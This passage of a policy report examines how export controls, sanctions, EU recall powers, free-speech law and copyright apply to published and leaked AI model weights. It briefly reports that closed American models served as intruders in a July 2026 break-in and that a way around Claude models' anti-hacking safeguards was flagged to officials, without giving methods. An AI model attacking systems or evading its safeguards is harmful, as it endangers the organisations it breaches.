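But a restriction may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026) examines this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* with a simple mathematical model in which each group gets an adequate substitute for the withheld weights after a random time. The chance that a group has one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. A well-funded criminal group or a state might steal a model, imitate a hosted one or buy access through a middleman, so it may have a higher λ than a small hospital's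 security team.

Commey starts by assuming that skilled attackers find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. After one year of withholding, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would give everyone the model, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. The rates are assumed, not measured, and defenders gain more from release because the rate assumed for attackers is higher.

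The model's third group, opportunistic attackers, have almost no other way to get such a capability, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. There may be a great many of them. Commey therefore does not conclude that developers should publish their weights. Each of the four policies he compared, from keeping the AI model on the developer's servers to releasing it with few restrictions, came out best under some assumptions.

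Commey's assumption that each group finds substitutes independently limits how well this fits current conditions, because the next open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. If it comes within a few months, neither group waits nearly as long as the year or more that his starting values imply. But Commey counts a group as having K3 only once it has the machines to run it, and a hospital may take longer than a criminal gang to get approval for a $96-an-hour server.

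Hugging Face had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 when it investigated the July 2026 break-in, and it turned to that model after closed models' safeguards hindered the investigation. According to its statement, quoted by Uren, software agents running on the model rebuilt the timeline, identified which credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

If American law had prohibited Chinese open-weight models that month, Hugging Face would have had to give up GLM-5.2 or break the law during the emergency. The ban would not have affected the intruders, which were closed American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now give selected security firms and researchers access to their most capable cyber models, through programs called Glasswing and Daybreak. These models could replace GLM-5.2 for a company that was admitted before an attack began and is willing to send the evidence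 to an outside firm.

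## Which laws reach weights that are already public?

Hugging Face could lawfully use GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because the United States had no general law against downloading a Chinese open-weight model. It still had none that December. Officials can license exports, freeze foreign companies' property and choose what the government buys, but these powers were designed for machines, money and secrets, and they lose most of their force over a file that anyone can download. China and the European Union also have rules, which they enforce mainly through the developer.

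### The exclusion for published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which took over most encryption software from the State Department's rules in the 1990s. The EAR's published exclusion exempts most public information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, software or technology is published once it is "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website or handing it out at a trade show is enough.

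An open-weight model on Hugging Face fits that description, so an American can send a copy to Beijing without an export license. The exclusion has only two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files used to make guns.

Leaked weights are a harder case, because the section does not mention the owner's consent. A person who passed on a leaked file could argue that the leak had made it "published". The government could answer that it never became "published", because the owner's legal claims still restrict further copying. The government's reading seems better, since otherwise a thief could remove an export control by posting the controlled file. But officials would still have to find and prosecute people for sharing a file that was already widely available online.

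There is a smaller doubt about whether Kimi K3 counts as published, because its license sets a condition for large hosting companies, which is a kind of restriction. It probably does count, since the condition limits a business and anyone can still pass on the file.

Export rules also restrict only what leaves the country or passes to foreigners, so even without the exclusion, they would not stop an American from downloading a Chinese model and running it at home.

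### The rule for closed weights

BIS has written only one rule that specifically controls weights, the AI Diffusion Rule. Published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it dealt mostly with chips but also added an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, to the control list. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending such weights to any country required a license, with an exception for companies from listed allied countries if they stored the weights securely.

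A common estimate of the computing used in training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so a model built like it would cross the threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. A very capable model could therefore stay below the threshold if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

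The rule did not apply to open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if they had passed 10²⁶ operations. Each strong open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. A Chinese developer could have lifted the controls on an American competitor's weights by publishing a better model. This exemption made sense because there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download better ones.

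The rule was strict for weights that remained secret. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it covered models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, as well as fine-tuned or compressed copies. Approved foreign data centers had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully checked service over it. For a file the size of K3, that would have applied to any connection faster than about 0.8 megabits a second. The guidelines that set these limits ended with a statement that nothing in them prevented the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

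Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the watchdog agency that works for Congress. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it planned to withdraw the rule and would not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Pillsbury, a law firm, wrote that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 on November 19, 2026.

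Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### The order against Anthropic

Ten months later, the government showed it could act much faster against models whose weights had not been published. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that, according to public reports, another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

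Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the models were unavailable by midnight. Anthropic said the government had given no details of its security concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The order ended within four weeks. A Shenzhen trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心, listed the order's withdrawal in the July 6 issue of its weekly digest, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

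The order worked in practice because Anthropic held the only copies its customers could use. The order's legal basis was much weaker. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. He cited a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. He also relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

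Anthropic was probably not exporting anything. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export if it "releases" the technology to that person. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on someone else's computer is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

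The government's best argument was based on distillation, the kind of imitation that Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of. If a buyer can reproduce a model's abilities from enough of its answers, selling access might amount to transferring the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct readable source code from a finished program, yet the EAR does not treat showing a foreigner the program as an export of its source code. This is a good reply, although distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program.

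A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

The department would have had a stronger case if Anthropic had given a foreign engineer a copy of the weights, because access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to the same essay. But if Anthropic had published the weights on June 11, the published exclusion would have applied, and the company could not have shut off access. The letter might have persuaded it to take down its own download page, but other people would have kept their copies.

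Users had a downloadable alternative the next day. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and redistribute it, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. These releases must have been in preparation before Lutnick wrote his letter, but their timing gave foreign customers a reason to prefer downloadable models, which no government could switch off.

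### The exception for gun files

The US government has tried to control at least one kind of published file that a machine can use directly. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down because they might be weapons data that needed an export license. Defense Distributed complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay.

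The group sued in 2015. Three years later the department settled and agreed to let it publish, but several states went to court and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan. In January 2020 the government moved many guns, and the files for making them, from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's rules. The published exclusion in those rules would normally have freed any file already online from control, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) added an exception, section 734.7(c).

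The exception covers files posted online for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), a design file also counts if ordinary software can convert it into that form with little or no further work. Anyone who wants to post such a file needs a license first.

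Twenty states and the District of Columbia challenged the move, and a judge's order kept the files under the State Department's stricter rules for more than a year, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision, and did not rule on whether the new exception was wise or constitutional. The exception took effect on May 26, 2021.

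BIS could write a similar exception for model weights. The published exclusion is a regulation, so BIS can change it without a new law. In a rule on another subject, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), BIS noted that it can make some such changes without first asking for public comment. A weight file also resembles a gun file in that both are ready for a machine to use. Courts might still find that requiring a license to publish weights violates the right to free speech.

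Such an exception could deter American developers and platforms, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. A willful violation of the export rules can bring up to twenty years in prison. The exception would do much less about existing copies. The Liberator files had been circulating for eight years when section 734.7(c) took effect, and that section does not make it a crime to download or keep them. Foreign websites could keep offering them to Americans.

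### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. R Street argues that such controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can count goods and check serial numbers. The June order is a partial counterexample, because one company controlled the service and nobody had to count anything. But that chokepoint disappears when the company publishes the model.

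Chips remain an obvious chokepoint. The rule that removed ECCN 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires sellers to get a license before exporting advanced chips to a foreign data center that will rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling.

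The rule will hardly affect a group that wants to run K3 for itself, because the limit on computing power is far above what that requires. BIS measures a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, and Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million TPP for a single data center or a linked group of them. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, enough for 47 of the sixteen-chip systems that can run K3. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model or serve millions of customers from abroad.

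It also depends on who the customer is and where it is headquartered. A company based in Germany could rent the same chips to run the same Chinese model. BIS could in theory write a rule about the model by requiring a license for chips that a data center will use to run a banned model. The data center would then have to know what its customers were running.

An essay for Just Security predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective". It proposed deciding how to release each model according to its particular risks. That decision would be made before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

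### Blacklists, sanctions and purchasing bans

For Americans who use Chinese models, export controls mostly point the wrong way. Several other measures could affect them, but each restricts something different.

The best-known trade blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a license to send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed company, but they can still receive things from it. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. The company kept publishing models, and Hugging Face used one of them eighteen months later. A listing could cause legal trouble for an engineer who sent Z.ai unpublished technical help, but it would not affect someone who only downloaded the weights. It could still deter a company with a cautious legal department from using the models, and its main practical effect is to make it harder for the developer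 to buy chips.

The June 22, 2026 issue of the digest from 深圳市商务发展促进中心 reports that Washington had put off listing more than a hundred Chinese firms and had suspended a rule that would have extended listings to companies' affiliates. The suspension runs until January 10, 2027, so for now a listed developer's affiliates do not automatically share its restrictions.

Sanctions from the Treasury Department are harsher. They freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. They would restrict a published model more if its license set commercial conditions than if its developer had simply given it away. Sanctions on Moonshot would make it illegal for a large American host to sign the agreement that K3's license requires. Sanctions on Z.ai would have less effect on GLM-5.2, because under its MIT license a host needs no agreement with Z.ai and owes it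 nothing.

The law behind most sanctions also has an exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges relied on it to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A user of Chinese weights could claim the same protection, and Legion LegalTech has raised the argument about Fable. No court has decided whether the exemption covers a model.

A 2019 executive order fits Chinese models better. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using technology in which a company from a hostile country has an interest. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this power a poor basis for the Anthropic order because it was designed for imports, but that objection doesn't apply to Chinese weights, which are imported. In June 2024 the department used the power to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United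 States and, from that September, from updating it. People who kept using the program faced no penalty, but they had a strong reason to stop because antivirus software is of little use without updates. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so a ban that spared existing users would be much less effective. The order also rests on the same law as most sanctions, so users could again claim the exemption for informational materials.

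A purchasing ban is the easiest of these measures to defend and enforce. The government decides what its agencies may buy and can apply the same limits to its contractors, who have to sign statements about what they supply. As Sharma noted, Congress's existing limits on Chinese models all work this way. Defining a Chinese model is difficult, however. Rio de Janeiro's nominally Brazilian model is derived from a Chinese one, and a contractor may not know which model its suppliers started from. The 2025 rule on closed weights addressed this by covering fine-tuned and compressed copies as well as the original, and a purchasing ban would need a similar provision.

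By December 2026 the government had discussed wider restrictions without adopting any. MacCarthy writes that some officials had suggested controls on Chinese open models as retaliation for distilling American ones. Companies campaigned against the idea. In *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, Tang (2026) reports that the Little Tech Association, a group representing nearly 200 startups, asked Washington not to block the models. Tang writes for an official Chinese newspaper, which has an obvious interest in the story, but the startups plausibly want to keep access because the models are cheap.

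On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees took the other side. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports their warning that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese models and that removing them later would take years. The chairs recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. The restrictions would be much narrower than a general ban because most private companies could still use K3, and they would rely on organizations that the government already inspects.

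### The Senate draft

A bill under discussion in the Senate would apply before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws on AI.

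The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By September 14 they had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

A power to block releases would be most useful against a developer that planned to publish its weights, because the government would have only one chance to stop the release. With a hosted model, officials could order the company to turn it off if they discovered a problem after launch. But the power would work only if the developer was under US jurisdiction. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. A US court could hardly stop Moonshot from uploading its weights in Beijing, although it might be able to order an American platform not to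 host them.

### China's draft limits

The Chinese government can reach Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai before they publish, but it has good reasons not to stop them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the government's support for open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say has left the country about two years behind the United States. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers a target to design for. If foreigners run the models on their own machines, Chinese companies can win users without supplying the chips.

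In August 2026, Cheung and Wang saw a compromise forming in which developers could release basic models freely, more advanced ones would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. On the day their analysis appeared, Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). So officials had not yet told China's largest AI companies to stop releasing weights.

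China's Ministry of Commerce moved toward formal limits with Announcement No. 48 of October 16. The draft limits reportedly begin at 2 trillion parameters and exclude technology that is already public. K3 and Qwen3.8 are large enough, but both were public before the announcement, so the limits would not cover them. China would then have the same gap as the United States, because neither government can usefully require a license for something that foreigners already have.

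Nor did the announcement immediately stop new releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nineteen days later.

A limit on the number of parameters would be easy to check, since anyone can read the size of a file, but also easy to avoid. A developer could train a model with 1.9 trillion parameters for longer before publishing it, or distill a larger model into a smaller one. Small models that run on a laptop would be far below the limit, however good they became at one dangerous skill.

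If China did enforce such a limit, suppressing a leaked American model would gain more time, because an open-weight substitute would take longer to appear. This benefit to American officials would depend on Beijing, which could later lift the limit.

### Recall in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct language about taking a model back. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers in those talks binding. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses its request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

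The Act exempts open-weight models under free licenses from some duties, but not if they pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the estimate used above, a model like K3 would exceed that after about 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than Moonshot used for the much smaller Kimi K2. K3 is therefore very likely covered. A foreign provider of such a model must also appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission could contact.

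The Act does not define recall for a model. It does define recall for an AI *system*, a finished product such as a chatbot, as getting it back from the organizations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means stopping further supply. These ideas come from product safety law, where a manufacturer can ask customers to return a dangerous toaster and count how many come back. But a person who sends back a weight file can keep an identical copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, says that once developers release such models, "they cannot be recalled".

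The developer could still remove the files from its own page, ask Hugging Face to take down mirrors, warn the users it knew about, and publish a safer version. If its license required large hosts to sign an agreement, as K3's does, it could also end those agreements and insist that the hosts stop selling access. Together these steps would cut off many of the casual users who rely on a hosting company. A developer that used the MIT license would have much less leverage, because it has already given everyone permission to use and share the model.

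Article 93 also applies only to providers. A hospital in Lyon that had downloaded K3 would not receive the Commission's request. National authorities can, however, order a dangerous AI system off the market, including one built on a recalled model. The Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone running the model at home for such purposes could ignore the recall without breaking this law.

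The prospect of such rules may have more effect than a recall would, by changing what developers offer in Europe. Meta's licenses for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 do not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that handle images. Europeans can still easily get copies from the same websites, but European companies have no license to build products on them.

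## Could speech rights or weak ownership rights defeat a ban?

If the US government required a license to publish model weights, as it now does for gun files, a developer or a user would probably sue under the First Amendment. Separately, a company that wants leaked weights taken down may not own a copyright in them. American courts haven't settled whether such a license would be constitutional or whether weights can be copyrighted.

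### Can a list of numbers be speech?

The argument that weights are protected speech starts with the encryption and DeCSS rulings, in which judges accepted that computer code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights too, often alongside a paper, and other researchers analyze them to learn how the model works. In March 2024 the digital rights group CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might limit what the government could do about open models.

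Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor, replies in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the rulings protected source code, which people write and read. He thinks weights are more like *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into so that a processor can run it. Programmers hardly ever read object code. To illustrate, he shows a few lines of code that define a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little programming can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analyzing it with other software.

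Rozenshtein also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works may be to hand them one, but that does not make the padlock speech. For Rozenshtein, whether code counts as speech depends on whether people use it mainly to communicate or mainly to make a machine do something, and they use weights mainly to run a model.

SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that critics said would make weights harder to distribute. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also calls the free speech objection to the bill "quite weak", a view all its authors shared even though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court considered the objection.

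Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think weights are probably unprotected, although they expect courts to protect the programs that train and run a model. They favor restrictions on dangerous AI, and they overstate one precedent when they write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein's encryption case. As Rozenshtein notes, the judges expressly left that question open, and the court later withdrew their opinion.

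Courts should not deny weights speech protection just because people can't read them. A music file is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, yet a government that banned a song could hardly defend itself by saying it had banned only the file. But a music file contains a particular song, whereas a model can write almost anything. Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are therefore not the speech of its developer or its user. He still thinks the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that people use to speak.

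Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He adds that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave, much as a newspaper editor does. Paradis (2024) thinks language models arguably count as pure speech, which gets the strongest protection. Both arguments depend largely on a model's output, so they support a right to publish weights mainly where people need the weights to get that output, and most people can use a hosted model instead.

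Rozenshtein accepted that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as banning the sale of a video game would. He thought this would rarely matter because most people used hosted models. It would matter more if the ban also covered hosting companies, or if a user had to keep sensitive data in house, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 break-in. He also thought the First Amendment would apply to someone who published weights to protest AI regulation, though the government could still win.

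### The ruling on printable guns

The closest recent decision involves Defense Distributed, the group that published files for printing the Liberator pistol. In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone in the state who wasn't a licensed manufacturer. The group challenged the law, and on February 12, 2026, it lost in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and some neighboring states.

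In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, from plain text about gun laws to three-dimensional designs, but had not given the judges enough facts to decide whether the code was expressive. It had refused the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts.

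Under this test, a developer challenging a ban on weights would have to explain at the start how people use the weights to express something. It could argue that researchers study the files, or that the model produces text, unlike a plastic pistol. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the decision as improving technology companies' chances, because the court had confirmed that code can be protected. But a developer that argued only that weights are code, and that code is speech, would probably lose.

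In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in which it upheld New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something is protected automatically or only if there are further signs of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). If the Supreme Court refuses, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding in that circuit but not in the rest of the country.

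### Rules about function and rules about ideas

Even if weights count as speech, the government can regulate them for a good enough reason. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to a law that restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. Courts apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a law that affects speech for some other reason. The government then has to show only that the law is substantially related to an important interest and leaves people reasonable alternative ways to communicate.

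A ban on publishing any model that can take over a company network would mostly target what the model does, while a ban on models that praise the Chinese Communist Party would target ideas and almost certainly fail. Mark and Scher list several cases in which courts upheld rules about what software does. In one, from 2008, a judge let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. The appeals court in the DeCSS case had also allowed a ban aimed at the program's function.

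The distinction is harder to draw for a language model, because a model acts by producing text. A court might apply strict scrutiny because testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon means testing what it says. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States.

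Whether a ban on Chinese models survived in court would depend heavily on the reasons officials gave. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern that the app collected Americans' data. That reason would not fit weights on an American company's own machines, which can run without sending anything to China. Officials would do better to rely on evidence of the models' hacking skills or hidden security flaws than on complaints about propaganda, because in 1965 the Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the recipient asked for it.

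Courts can also strike down a restriction because of officials' motives, even if it might otherwise survive. MINT Research (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down the government's blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, partly because it was retaliation for the company's speech. A developer could make the same argument if officials banned its model after a public dispute, although the Anthropic case did not involve a right to publish weights.

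The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so developers can challenge laws that require them to disclose information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. According to Lawfare, a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but said xAI might eventually win, and the company appealed. A licensing law that required detailed public safety reports could face similar challenges.

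Whether a ban would work can also affect whether it is legal, because under intermediate scrutiny the government has to show that its rule would directly reduce a real harm. If a model is already on thousands of computers, the government would need evidence that a ban would keep the model away from enough dangerous users to matter.

### Permission before publication

A license requirement is a prior restraint, as Bernstein argued about encryption, so it is harder to defend than a punishment after publication. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers still use that phrase to describe how much the government must prove.

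Licensing systems can survive if they limit officials' discretion. Mark and Scher list four safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a license.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

A system that ignores the content of speech needs fewer safeguards. A court might view a limit based only on training compute as ignoring content, but would be less likely to if the limit depended on what the model writes.

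In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, because the government would lose little by setting deadlines and explaining its decisions, even if courts later decide that weights are unprotected. Without such safeguards, a court that considers weights to be speech could strike down the system just when officials want to stop a release.

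The old State Department licenses for encryption lacked most of these safeguards. The Senate draft would at least let a developer challenge a refusal in federal court. Quick decisions also look possible for a first round of tests, since the British and American institutes published preliminary results on Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after Moonshot announced the model. They might need much longer to study every serious risk.

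### The hydrogen bomb injunction

In March 1979, the government won a prior restraint against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb worked. The Atomic Energy Act treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The federal judge who ordered the magazine not to publish accepted that the order restricted speech, but he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

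The magazine obeyed and appealed. In September a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed its article that November. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months, but it did not bind the *Press Connection*.

The government could no longer argue that stopping *The Progressive* from publishing would keep the secret. The New York judge in the DeCSS case had an easier task because the number of existing copies did not matter under the DMCA. Under the much stricter test for prior restraints, the government has to show that the publication it wants to stop would cause the damage. It could therefore make a stronger case for blocking the first release of a model's weights than for blocking another copy once many exist.

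*The Progressive* is also a weak precedent for controlling AI. Only a trial court ruled on it, and Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs could do. They see no clear precedent for using a prior restraint against a speculative danger, even an existential one. The government would have a stronger case if testers had shown that a particular model could carry out a particular attack.

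### Who owns a weight file?

The owner of leaked weights would prefer to rely on copyright, because hosts already have a procedure for removing copyrighted files. But American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture because the applicant had named his machine as its only author. People choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic process calculates the weights.

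A developer could answer that a photographer doesn't choose every dot in a picture either, but copyright still does not cover a procedure or method of operation, however much creativity went into it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) describe weights as the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs, and conclude that they are largely not copyrightable. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, puts weights in a gap between copyright, which protects expression, and patents, which protect inventions.

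A court ruling that weights are purely functional would make a government ban easier to defend and the owner's copyright harder to prove. But weights could be speech even if nobody held a copyright in them, because the First Amendment protects facts and ideas, which nobody can copyright.

People whose work was used to train a model might have a better copyright claim than its developer. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, a London court had ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because its weights did not store them. If other courts follow the German approach, a songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorized could have grounds to demand the removal of its weight file, even if the developer could not.

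### Trade secrets and contracts

Weights that a company keeps to itself can be a trade secret, but that protection is easily lost once they leak. Under the California ruling on DeCSS, a court order against people who merely repost information may fail once the information is widely available. The company can still sue the thief for damages, and the government can prosecute the thief. The company's training methods may also remain trade secrets, because a copy of the weights does not reveal exactly how the company produced them.

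Legal action could accomplish more before stolen weights spread widely. Since 2016, federal law has let a judge order the seizure of property without warning, in extraordinary circumstances, to stop a trade secret from spreading. Such an order might recover the weights if investigators knew that one former employee had the only stolen copy, but not after thousands of people had downloaded them from a torrent.

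A trade secret claim also gives the owner less power over websites than a copyright claim does. Section 230, the law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, has an exception for intellectual property claims. But Congress said that the 2016 trade secret law does not count as an intellectual property law under other statutes. A federal court in Massachusetts relied on that in 2018 when it dismissed a trade secret claim against the job review site Glassdoor. A website hosting leaked weights could make the same argument.

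Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Mistral could have sued the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, but a stranger who downloaded it from a forum had promised Mistral nothing. Henderson and Lemley also ask what the developer of an open-weight model is licensing if there is no copyright in the weights. A user may have agreed to the license terms as a contract, but federal copyright law can override a contract claim that is really a copyright claim, and courts in different parts of the country disagree about when it does.

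The law that the studios used against DeCSS would probably not make up for weak ownership rights in weights, because it protects only digital locks on copyrighted works. The main federal hacking law can apply to someone who broke into a developer's computers, but it is a poor fit for people who copied the file later. Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. They think many such terms should be unenforceable because the terms hinder research and competition, and they would rather have lawmakers ban specific harmful uses.

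### What happens before a court rules

A doubtful legal claim can still get files removed. GitHub disabled 403 repositories after Meta's notice about LLaMA, although nobody had established that Meta held a copyright in the weights. A host that refuses a notice risks a lawsuit over a file that earns it little or nothing. The developer that sends the notice risks much less, because the DMCA punishes a false claim only if the sender knows it is false.

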